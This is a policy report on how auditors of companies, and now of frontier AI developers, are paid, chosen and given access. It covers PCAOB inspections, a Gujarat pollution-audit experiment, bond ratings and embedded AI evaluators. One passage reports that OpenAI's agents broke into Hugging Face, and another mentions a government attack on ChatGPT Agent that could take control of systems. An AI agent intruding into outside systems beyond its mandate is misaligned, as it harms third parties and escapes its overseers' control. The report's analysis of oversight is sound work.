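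A deficiency is a gap in the audit evidence, and the accounts may still be accurate, so these findings do not mean that 40% of company accounts are wrong. In 2023 inspectors reviewed 59 Ernst & Young audits and found deficiencies in 22. The PCAOB (2024) reported that, in connection with that inspection, two clients revised their reports on internal controls and Ernst & Young changed its opinion on those controls to adverse. An audit of an AI company's access controls would be deficient if the auditor attested to them after reading only the written policy, even if the controls were excellent.

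The sample is also not representative. Inspectors choose audits partly by risk and usually examine only the riskier parts of each one, so the rate probably overstates how common such gaps are. However, the PCAOB warns that an inspection report is not a "balanced report card" and gives no assurance about faults it does not mention, so a clean report does not show that a firm's audits were sound.

Finally, the deficiency rate depends on how hard inspectors look. In 2010 the PCAOB told its inspectors to concentrate on internal controls, and the share of Big Four audits with a deficiency in that area rose from 3.8% that year to 32.7% in 2013. Audits are very unlikely to have worsened that much in three years. Restatements fell by 53% between 2013 and 2022, according to a figure cited by NACD, the American association of company directors. But restatements understate the number of errors, because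 they include only those that somebody caught.

The Big Four's drop to 8% in 2025 is therefore hard to interpret. George Kramer, a lawyer at the PCAOB for 12 years, questions it in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026). Continuing the earlier trend would have given 14% to 17%. Ernst & Young fell from 37% in 2023 to 28% and then 5%. Kramer puts the odds of the Big Four's overall drop happening by chance at 1 in 14,000. That makes luck in sampling an unlikely explanation, but the drop could still reflect a real improvement or a change in how inspectors chose audits. The year before, the PCAOB published a staff study to explain the better results, but it published none this time.

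Kramer also noticed that the four reports all carried the same date in 2025 but were spread over nine weeks in 2026, with Ernst & Young's last. He suspects that the board removed findings its staff had proposed, or, less probably, that the SEC did. Firms may challenge a draft report in private, and the law keeps the exchange confidential. He concedes that his theory rests on more than one speculation, and he has no direct evidence of interference. Still, readers cannot tell from the published rate whether audits improved or inspectors became more lenient, and the PCAOB has changed substantially since 2023.

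### The PCAOB in late 2026

In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members, reduced its budget and made it cut staff. The PCAOB's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, took over in early 2026 after four decades at Ernst & Young, and his term runs to October 2030, according to Dnews' *U.S. Audit Regulator Jim Logothetis Heads to Athens* (2026). The SEC's chief accountant, who can rule on a firm's appeal against an inspection finding, is another former Ernst & Young partner. Kramer wants both to confirm that they stayed out of any decision on their old firm's report.

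The changes have continued. In June Logothetis set out plans to revamp inspections and a new standard on audit firms' quality control (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). In August the PCAOB said it would close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). The PCAOB is still operating, though, and on 3 November it proposed a rule change to help companies that switch to half-yearly reporting (Corso 2026, *PCAOB Floats Change That Could Aid Semiannual Reporting*). The same day three accountants in Southeast Asia sued it, alleging that it had exceeded the limits Congress set (Perera 2026, *Asia-Based Accountants Say PCAOB Overstepped Authority*).

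A compulsory levy on listed companies funds the PCAOB, but it did not protect the inspectors from the SEC. Anyone setting up a similar body for AI would have to decide who can dismiss the inspectors as well as who pays them.

### Four firms

Eight large accounting firms dominated the audits of big companies in the 1980s, and mergers had reduced them to five by 1998. The four that remained after Andersen collapsed now audit companies that make up about 80% of the value of the American stock market. A multinational needs an auditor with offices wherever it operates, and few firms have them. Independence rules narrow the choice further by barring a firm from auditing a company to which it sells certain other services. In 2008 the U.S. Government Accountability Office reported that 82% of the large companies it surveyed thought they had three or fewer firms to choose from.

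In its 2005 settlement, KPMG admitted to selling fraudulent tax shelters, paid a penalty, and accepted an outside monitor and limits on its tax practice. A court dismissed the deferred criminal charge in 2007. Prosecutors might have been less lenient if there had been eight large audit firms instead of four, though that is a guess. A conviction could have forced thousands of companies to look for an auditor among the other three. Clients do not discipline auditors either. DeFond and Lennox cite earlier research in which American auditors lost no significant market share after bad inspection reports. When auditors are scarce, a regulator can credibly threaten only penalties that a firm can survive, such as fines or a ban on one partner.

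Europe targeted concentration and familiarity more directly. A 2014 EU law, which has applied since 2016, requires listed companies, banks and insurers to change audit firms after ten years, though member states may extend this to 20 if the company puts the audit out to tender. The law also bans auditors from providing many other services to the companies they audit and caps fees for the rest at 70% of the average audit fee. Britain reconsidered its rules after Carillion, a large construction and outsourcing company with clean audit opinions from KPMG, collapsed in January 2018. Official reviews proposed a stronger regulator and compulsory joint audits with a smaller firm. The Big Four agreed to run their British audit practices separately from their consulting arms, but the legislation for a new regulator stalled for years.

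### How far the evidence goes

The record gives strong support to these claims:

- Auditors work more carefully when an outside body can inspect them, and some of the gain reaches clients whom the inspectors have no power over.
- A published deficiency rate mixes the quality of audits with the choices of inspectors, so a change in it needs an explanation before anyone relies on it.

It gives weak support to these:

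- Consulting fees make auditors somewhat more tolerant of flattering estimates.
- A change of partner brings errors to light around the handover. The best evidence comes from one country.
- Compulsory change of audit firm costs more than it gains in the early years. Its effect on independence over a longer period is unclear.

It gives no support to these:

- The specific services banned in 2002 were, on average, the ones that damaged audits.
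- Inspection improves the testing of information-technology controls, the work nearest to checking who can copy a model's weights.
- An inspectorate with its own source of money will stay independent of the government that appoints it.

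## Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

American companies still pay their auditors and can replace them, so studies of the 2002 reforms cannot show what happens when an outsider chooses the auditor. Better evidence comes from Indian factories, where researchers took the choice away from the audited companies, and from the American bond market of the 1970s, where a rating agency began to charge the companies it rated. Both suggest reports become more favourable under the client-pays model, in which the audited company chooses and pays its own auditor. It is harder to say how much of this effect comes from the payment itself.

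### What bad news costs an auditor

The standard account of the incentive comes from two 1981 papers by DeAngelo, *Auditor size and audit quality* and a companion paper. She defined audit quality as the market's estimate of the probability that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. Discovery depends on the auditor's skill and effort, and reporting depends on what the auditor stands to lose.

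*On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) summarises an explanation of how clients can put pressure on their auditors. A first audit is expensive because the auditor has to learn the client's business, and later audits cost less. Audit firms compete for new clients by charging less than the first audit costs them, which accountants call low-balling, and recover the loss from later fees. The auditor loses those later profits if the client leaves, so a client can put pressure on it by threatening to go, even if it buys only audits.

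Suppose an auditor expects to make $0.5 million a year from a client for ten years. Profits that arrive later are worth less today, and at a discount rate of 10% the ten payments are worth:

$0.5 million × (1 − 1.1⁻¹⁰) ÷ 0.1 ≈ $3.07 million

If the auditor finds a serious fault and reports it, the client leaves and the auditor loses $3.07 million. If it signs a false report instead, it keeps the client but has a 5% chance of being caught. Reporting the fault is more profitable only if 5% of the penalty is more than $3.07 million, so the penalty must exceed about $61 million. The penalty includes fines, damages and any business the auditor loses elsewhere. If the truth takes five years to come out, the same discounting raises the figure to about $99 million.

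Few auditors do this calculation, and many would report the fault whatever the consequences for them. The calculation shows only how strong the incentive to stay silent is. It also assumes that an auditor who reports a fault always loses the client. If that happened half the time, the penalty needed would fall by half. Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had demonstrated a significant learning curve in auditing. The calculation doesn't need one, because it depends only on the auditor wanting to keep the client, whatever makes later audits profitable.

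A regulator could raise the penalty or the chance of discovery, or reduce what an honest auditor loses. If an outside body assigns the auditor, and the report doesn't affect the auditor's next assignment, the auditor loses nothing by reporting bad news. The table compares several arrangements using the same figures. Its last row assumes that an auditor could save $0.2 million by skipping most of the work.

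| Arrangement | What the auditor gains by cheating | Penalty needed if 5% are caught | Penalty needed if 20% are caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client can dismiss the auditor at any time | $3.07 million | $61 million | $15 million |
| Client must keep the auditor for five years, then may renew for five | $1.18 million, seen from the start | $24 million | $6 million |
| Outside body assigns the auditor | Nothing | None | None |
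| Outside body assigns the auditor, who can skip the work unnoticed | $0.2 million | $4 million | $1 million |

A guaranteed term helps less as it nears its end. By the end of the fifth year, the renewal is worth $1.9 million and the penalty needed has risen to $38 million. A ban on renewal would remove that pressure. Even under outside assignment, the client can offer a bribe, although it would have to do so explicitly enough for the auditor to understand, and both would be taking a legal risk. An auditor whose fee is safe can also do very little work, so somebody still has to check the work.

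### Why reputation needs many clients

DeAngelo thought that the risk of losing other clients would keep an auditor honest. If a false report for one client came to light, the others might leave, because a discredited auditor's signature would be worth little to them. She described the profits from all the auditor's clients as a "collateral bond", which the auditor puts at risk whenever it cheats for one of them.

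In the example, the bond is large enough if the auditor has more than 20 other clients of the same size and would lose them all. At a 5% chance of discovery, the profit from 20 clients equals the $61 million penalty. An auditor with 100 clients easily meets this condition. An auditor with four clients has only three others to lose, so the chance of discovery would have to be more than one in three for the bond to be large enough.

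Arruñada's *Audit Quality* (2000) likewise treats the spread of fee income across clients as the key private incentive for good audits. There are so few frontier AI companies that an auditor specialising in them could not spread its fees widely enough to have much of this incentive, even if it worked for all of them.

Evidence from accounting broadly supports DeAngelo. Lennox's *Are large auditors more accurate than small auditors?* found that large auditors' reports were more accurate and gave better warning of financial distress, after allowing for differences between their clients. However, large auditors also have more to lose in lawsuits, which would produce the same pattern. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) found that local offices of audit firms were stricter with larger clients, even though a large client might be expected to have more influence over a single office. The offices gave more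 going-concern warnings to larger clients that were potentially distressed, and larger clients in general had smaller accruals.

But a bond that belongs to the whole firm may not restrain the partners on a single account, as Andersen's work for Enron showed.

Reputation also keeps auditors strict only if clients want strict auditors. A listed company usually has some reason to want one, because investors who distrust its accounts will pay less for its shares. A company that needs a signature only to satisfy a rule may prefer an auditor known for leniency. A bad reputation also matters less if clients have no other auditor to turn to. A small number of auditors can strengthen the effect of reputation, because each then has more clients to lose, but a small number of clients weakens it, and frontier AI has few auditors and few clients.

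### Shopping for an opinion

A client that can choose its auditor can look for one who will agree with it, which is called opinion shopping. It does not have to dismiss its current auditor, because an auditor who knows that a competitor would sign off has a reason to do so before the client switches.

Opinion shopping can distort reports even if every auditor is honest. Suppose four auditors independently judge a doubtful claim, and each has a 30% chance of accepting it. A company assigned one of these auditors has a 30% chance of approval, while a company that can consult all four before choosing has a 76% chance of finding at least one who will accept the claim. Companies gain most from shopping where competent people disagree, and AI safety has few settled standards.

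Price competition makes matters worse if some clients want only the signature, because an auditor who has agreed the result in advance can skip the work and charge less than one who does it. Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India, had a market like this.

### The experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required factories with a high potential to pollute to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions on three visits a year and sends a report to the state regulator. As safeguards, auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. People still distrusted the reports. Auditors and plants told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues that a plant could buy a report for $200 to $300 (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting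 Firms*, 2013). Taking the measurements properly at a typical textile plant cost about $800.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that the audit rule covered. They left 240 plants under the old system and made four changes at the other 233, which they had picked at random:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
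- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900. That was nearly twice the average price under the old system and enough to cover the measurements.
- Technical staff from independent engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings, at the same places and without warning. Half of these re-checks took place within ten days of the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks earned about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned about $700.

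Late in the second year, the colleges also re-measured a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors that they might. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, including 73% that were at 75% to 100% of the limit. The colleges found that 59% were over the limit and only 19% were in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

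At the plants with the new arrangement, the rate of false reports fell by 23 percentage points, to about 5%. Some dishonesty remained, since auditors still reported particle levels just under the limit at 39% of these plants, while the re-checks found such levels at 14%.

Many audit firms worked under both systems; 15 of the 34 did so in the second year. Duflo and colleagues could therefore compare each firm's reports under the two systems, and found that a firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new one. Better auditors joining the new system cannot explain this difference, and neither can the extra income, because a firm could have spent it on its work at either kind of plant.

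About six months after the last audit, average emissions at the plants with the new arrangement were 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the gap, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions and many stayed over the limit.

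This is because the regulator rarely punished smaller violations severely, so honest reports gave only the worst polluters much reason to clean up. When a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, the regulator threatened closure or cut off its electricity in under 10% of cases. When a plant exceeded ten times the limit, the regulator did so in more than 70% of cases. Duflo and colleagues estimated that the new arrangement cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, but called these figures far from definitive.

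The experiment's main limit is that it tested four changes as a package. The sample was too small to test each one separately, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from taking the choice of auditor away from the plants and how much from the re-checks or the better pay. In terms of the earlier sum, the package both reduced what an honest auditor would lose and raised the chance of catching a dishonest one.

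Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the new arrangement depend on one another. Re-checks would do little if plants could still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still win business. Higher pay without re-checks would tempt auditors to keep the money or share it with the plant. Some evidence suggests that paying for accuracy has a separate effect. Reported pollution at plants under the new arrangement rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when that pay began, but the comparison was not randomised.

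The researchers followed the plants for only two years, and they warn that the people doing the re-checks might in time collude with the auditors. The researchers also cite work by Max Bazerman and others arguing that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. If so, better incentives would not help much. The Gujarat results count against the strongest version of that claim, but these auditors spent only about a day at a plant on each visit. Keeping an auditor impartial after six months inside an AI company would be a harder test of incentives.

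### When bond issuers began to pay

A bond rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), the two main American agencies, used to charge the investors who read their ratings. In 1970 Moody's began charging the issuers, the companies that sell the bonds, and S&P did the same in July 1974.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's began charging issuers four years before S&P did, and during that time its ratings were higher than S&P's. Once S&P also charged issuers, S&P's ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in companies' finances cannot explain why S&P caught up, because it would have raised Moody's ratings as well.

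S&P's ratings rose only for bonds with a greater conflict of interest, where the issuer was likely to pay higher fees or had weaker credit and so more to gain from a better rating. Jiang and colleagues (2011), in a summary of the paper, put the average rise at about a fifth of a rating category. That cut the issuer's interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points, saving it $51,000 a year in 1974, or over $222,000 in 2010 money. The average effect was modest, but S&P had many other issuers and a reputation to protect, the conditions under which DeAngelo's bond should hold best.

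A higher rating can still be accurate, however. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (Bonsall, 2014) studied the same changes and compared the ratings with what later happened to the companies. After the agencies began charging issuers, they predicted defaults earlier and more accurately than agencies that still charged investors. Companies they rated more optimistically also went on to earn higher profits. Bonsall attributes these results to the private information an agency gets through its contract with the issuer.

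Bonsall's measure is the better test of accuracy, because Jiang and colleagues used another agency's opinion as their benchmark. But both findings can be true, since private information could have improved ratings on average while fees biased the doubtful cases in the issuer's favour. If so, a reform that ended the tie between auditor and company without guaranteeing access to the company's private information could make reports more independent but less accurate.

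Ratings can also be biased when someone other than the rated company pays for them. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds that offered higher yields. Some investors must hold more capital against low-rated bonds, so a generous rating lets them earn the higher yield while holding less capital. This is a draft paper about a single agency, but the same problem applies to AI audits. An investor about to sell shares in an AI company might want a clean report as much as the company does, so an audit fund paid for by investors would not necessarily be neutral.

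### What carries over to AI companies

Gujarat's old system had certificates, time limits and penalties for false reports, but most of its audits were still worthless. Written rules for AI auditors could fail in the same way if the companies choose the auditors and nobody checks their work. The results for audit firms that worked under both systems suggest that replacing the auditors would not have been enough either.

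A low price is another warning sign. If a company paid much less for an audit of its internal access controls than it would cost to trace every copy of its models, the auditor probably did not trace them. Even an honest report would change little unless someone acted on it, since the Indian plants cleaned up only where the regulator was likely to punish them.

The re-checks are much harder to reproduce in AI audits. Another team with the same instruments can repeat a pollution reading a few days later at modest cost. An attestation that no single employee can copy a model depends on interviews, system logs and judgement about which gaps matter. A second team would need nearly the same access and almost as much time as the first. Permissions might have changed in the meantime, so a different answer would not prove that the first auditor was wrong. Each extra team would also learn where the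 weights are and how the company protects them. Where re-checks are this difficult, the choice of the first auditor matters more. In an idealised comparison by Stein and colleagues, an auditor chosen by the company has a reason to be lenient to win repeat work, while one chosen by a public body has a reason to do the work well.

If re-checks are rare, the chance of catching a false attestation may be well below 5%. A theft of model weights might never become public, and investigators might not connect it with the audit. If the chance of detection were 1%, the penalty in the worked example would have to exceed $307 million. A small nonprofit evaluator could not pay that, and bankruptcy would limit its loss to what it has. Heavier penalties can therefore only partly deter specialist auditors from making false attestations.

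Random assignment would also work differently in frontier AI. In Gujarat, more auditors wanted the work than the researchers had plants to assign. There are only a handful of frontier AI companies, so an auditor that offended one would soon be assigned to it again. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor must first learn the client's business, as it would here, but these would give the auditor more time to grow close to the company.

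Evaluators such as METR that take no fees from AI companies also have a reason to avoid harsh reports, because a company can respond by withdrawing their access, just as it can dismiss a paid auditor.

Some parts of an AI audit are closer to a pollution reading because they can be checked directly. A second evaluator can re-run a set of model tests if the company keeps the same version available. An inspector can pick an employee account at random and see whether it can copy a checkpoint. This takes little time once the inspector has access, but it covers only the accounts the inspector tries.

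## Who pays for outside checks of AI companies today, and what can the companies withhold?

Donors pay for most of METR's work, investors back the evaluators Vals AI and Goodfire, and Anthropic pays Accenture directly. These evaluators face different financial pressures, but nearly all of them need AI companies to give them access. Even a company that pays an evaluator nothing can decide what the evaluator sees, which employees it may interview, what it may publish and whether to invite it back.

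### Where the money comes from

METR is funded mainly by donations. Its supporters include foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences, pooled charitable funds, individuals, and the UK AI Security Institute, which also tests models itself. A small part of METR's income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office, which enforces the EU's safety rules for the most capable models. METR refuses money from frontier AI companies and gifts that their employees make or direct. Its rule on gifts used to be looser, and Barnes, METR's founder, once wrote that it was open to donations from such employees if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half its funding.

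Donors committed around $71 million to METR in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. METR's tax filing shows $13.6 million in contributions for all of 2024 (CNBC, 2026). The two figures are not directly comparable because donors may pay the new commitments over several years, but METR can afford to refuse company money.

Donors have preferences too, as an AI company could fairly point out. Some of METR's supporters presumably give because they fear what AI could do, and they may find an alarming report more worthwhile than a reassuring one. But unlike the company, donors do not control the evidence METR needs.

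The free model usage that METR accepts from AI companies supports its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. If a company stopped supplying it, METR would have to buy it or do less work.

Other organisations take money from AI companies. OpenAI pays outside testers in money or subsidised computing, and the payment never depends on whether the results are favourable, according to a summary of its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) by Stan Ventures, a marketing agency. In 2024 Anthropic offered to pay outsiders to build difficult tests for its models, according to Tarantola's *Anthropic aims to fix one of the biggest problems in AI*. Paying someone to build a test does less harm to independence than paying them to judge a model, because other people can run the test and see whether it works. Epoch AI, a research organisation, gets most of its income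 from grants and donations but also takes money from AI companies, including Google.

Vals AI is a for-profit startup that tests how well models perform industry-specific tasks. CNBC reported that it announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026 and grew from eight employees to about 30 that year. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, also has investors. Investors want a company to grow or be sold, and an evaluator's most likely customers and buyers include the companies it evaluates.

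Taxpayers fund the British and American government institutes. Charitable grants also support some public oversight. Founders Pledge, which directs money from entrepreneurs to charities, describes grants of $500,000 to FAR.AI and $200,000 to Apart Research for tests of whether models manipulate people. The FAR.AI grant pays for tests that the European AI Office will use, because the office has a mandate to enforce the EU's AI rules but, in Founders Pledge's view, lacks the capacity.

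| Support | Who receives it | Pressure it can create |
|---|---|---|
| Fees from AI companies | Accenture; some outside testers of OpenAI's models | To keep the client |
| Free or subsidised computing | METR; some outside testers of OpenAI's models | To keep the supply, though an evaluator with enough money could buy its own |
| Donations and grants | METR; Epoch AI; FAR.AI | To produce findings that interest donors |
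| Investment | Vals AI; Goodfire | To win customers or sell the business |
| Taxes | UK AI Security Institute; US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | To suit the government of the day |

Transluce and SecureBio are nonprofits. Transluce develops methods for examining AI systems, and SecureBio works on biological risks. When OpenAI announced in November that Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire would work inside the company, neither ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* nor Mother Jones mentioned a fee. Readers of the resulting reports will need to know whether there was one.

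### Access as a second currency

Outside evaluators can pay to use a public model, but they need the developer's cooperation to examine an unreleased one. By September 2026 METR had listed 15 evaluations of particular models or groups of models, and the developers had cooperated in 12 of them. The other three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. All seven risk assessments on the list, which look at a company's safeguards or its reasoning about risk, needed the company's cooperation.

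A company can attach conditions to the access it gives an outside evaluator. Before METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of the model and the model's raw chain of thought, the unedited reasoning a model writes before it answers. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement. METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its post that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text.

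Access can influence an evaluator even if the company never threatens to withdraw it. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research investigated. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, they later wrote that they had worried about deterring developers from bringing in outsiders after serious incidents, and that this worry had affected their judgement in drafting, editing and redacting the report. They edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said OpenAI's redactions had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

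This pressure affects even an evaluator that cares only about public safety. Suppose an evaluator expects to review a company twice a year for five years and believes a blunt report would raise the chance of losing all ten reviews from 5% to 15%. Blunt wording would then lose it one future review on average. If it thinks its reviews make the public safer, it has a respectable reason to soften the wording. An auditor afraid of losing fees would do the same, so the public can't tell the two motives apart.

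Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence and was a US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that auditors worry they might lose business after an unfavourable report.

However, evaluators do not always lose access when they criticise a company. Five months after METR published its critical review of Anthropic's risk report in May 2026, Anthropic gave METR far wider access than before. By then Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly promised to embed independent evaluators, and dropping a well-known critic would have made the promise look insincere. Control over access therefore gives a company less power over an evaluator the public recognises. A small evaluator whose removal would go unnoticed lacks this protection,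 and one case can't show how often other evaluators soften their reports without telling readers.

Government institutes also depend on voluntary access, but they can still produce findings that are uncomfortable for companies. The American institute found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent. Its attack worked about half the time and could have let an outsider take control of computer systems the agent was using. OpenAI published this result. A government could make access compulsory by law, which no private evaluator can do.

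### The evaluators' minimum conditions

On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match Anthropic. Six days later, evaluators and researchers published an open letter on the terms they thought such arrangements needed, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It had over 100 signatories at first and more than 200 by mid-October, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. They asked for at least these conditions:

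- A frontier AI company should not own or govern its evaluators, have other significant business with them, or reward them according to what they find.
- It should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where their conclusions differ.
- Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, their findings and the terms of their access, and to speak to the company's board. The company may ask for redactions only for a limited time, to protect a short list of interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
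- The company should not retaliate against an evaluator for unflattering conclusions, and the evaluator's funding should be secure if it reaches them.
- Evaluators should have the access of highly privileged employees, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff. The only exceptions are for sensitive data that belongs to customers and other outsiders.

The letter is a useful standard for comparison, but evaluators helped to write terms that would apply to them. The signatories include the heads of Transluce and Vals AI, a manager at SecureBio and a member of METR's policy staff. All signed in a personal capacity, but their organisations would gain from guaranteed access and secure funding.

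The letter rules out rewards that depend on the findings, but it allows a company to pay its evaluator an ordinary fee. Miles Brundage and colleagues would not allow such fees at their top two assurance levels, although Brundage signed the letter. The forum has a more detailed voluntary standard, AEF-1, which the signatories cite as an example of the terms they want.

### Evaluators with other business

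Accenture was Anthropic's first embedded evaluator. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, is to attack Anthropic's models to find weaknesses, test their safeguards and assess whether they behave as intended. Anthropic said it was paying for this directly because of the work's "importance and urgency". It acknowledged that nobody had settled how to fund independent evaluation, and said the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. Anthropic and its critics want much the same funding arrangement eventually, but disagree about what is acceptable until then.

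The letter's conditions allow Anthropic to pay Accenture a fee, but the two companies' joint business group is a problem. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reports that they also expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to expand evaluation capacity. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* instead reports a commitment of $1 billion each. In October, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic listed independence among its requirements for evaluators, who must own no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture meets that requirement only if "dependence" means needing Anthropic's money to survive.

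Accenture's size gives it some protection against pressure from Anthropic. The fees Anthropic pays are probably a small part of Accenture's revenue, and Accenture plans to do the same work for other AI developers. If it were caught slanting a report in Anthropic's favor, it would risk its reputation with all of them. But Arthur Andersen was also large, and its partners still gave in to Enron. The people at Faculty who work on Anthropic's account may also care more about keeping it than Accenture as a whole does.

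Anthropic is also in talks with Hugging Face, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The chipmaker Nvidia confirmed in September that it was buying Hugging Face. Nvidia earns money when AI companies build larger models, so Hugging Face, as its subsidiary, might hesitate to recommend that an Nvidia customer slow down. The letter's ban on ownership covers frontier AI companies, and it is unclear whether the signatories would extend it to those companies' main supplier.

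Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, chose Goodfire as an embedded assessor. The Information, as cited by thezvi, reported that OpenAI had also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but that Goodfire turned the idea down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire was not working towards a sale. Still, an assessor is in an awkward position if its client might buy it or its client's rival holds shares in it.

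A more basic question is whether Goodfire's work is an audit at all. OpenAI wants Goodfire to monitor training runs, find faults and help fix them, and says its own researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. This looks like contract work to thezvi. It may well be valuable, but it would create a self-review threat if Goodfire later attested that the same models were safe.

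### Two embedded programmes

Anthropic gave METR access on 15 October 2026, a month before OpenAI announced its four assessors. Both companies chose their own evaluators, but the terms differ considerably.

| | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Some internal models, data and tools, which vary with the task; no access to Slack, the staff messaging system |
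| Excluded | Customer data, legally privileged material and, as a rule, model architecture | Anything outside the scope agreed for each assessor |
| Interviews | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with colleagues | OpenAI approves the employees; assessors may ask for others |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may object publicly | At Apollo, any confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion; Apollo may explain the effect |
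| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Apollo will publish two reports; Transluce may not publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Payment | METR takes none | METR takes none; press accounts mention no fees for the others |

Anthropic's terms for METR come close to meeting the letter's conditions. They fall short mainly by excluding model architecture, because the letter allows exceptions only for data belonging to customers and other outsiders. Anthropic fears leaks because METR's staff may also work for other companies, though it will generally share architectural details after internal approval if the stakes justify it, according to Clubic. METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work.

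Anthropic gives other evaluators much less access. It is developing three tiers, and only METR is in the top one. Evaluators in the lowest tier make narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. SecureBio is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards.

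In September Anthropic said that embedded specialists would have access "comparable to an employee's". In October it said its partnerships with Accenture and everyone else except METR were at an early stage, with more limited access. Anthropic has therefore kept its pledge only for METR so far.

OpenAI's programme is further from the employee-level access that its chief executive promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees at all, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Mother Jones reported that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of an assessor's team. (Its parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which OpenAI denies.)

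The scope of these checks is also narrow. Transluce has six weeks to examine the tests OpenAI uses to judge its models' behaviour late in training. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. It will set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey. thezvi notes that none of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies. By contrast, METR may publish assessments of Anthropic's practices as well as its models.

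OpenAI replied to NPR that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI has already agreed in principle to a second, longer project in early 2027 that would give Transluce access to more models.

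Its programme also does better than Anthropic's on one of the letter's conditions, because it started with four organisations. But each organisation has a separate task. If Apollo concludes that training did not encourage models to resist their developers, none of the other three is assigned to check that claim, so the public may never learn whether a second evaluator would have disagreed.

Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The most important difference is that the regulator appoints a bank's examiners and the bank can't send them away, whereas Anthropic chose METR and nothing in the announced terms obliges it to keep METR. The same is true of OpenAI and its assessors, who are working on short pilots.

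### The fight over what evaluators may publish

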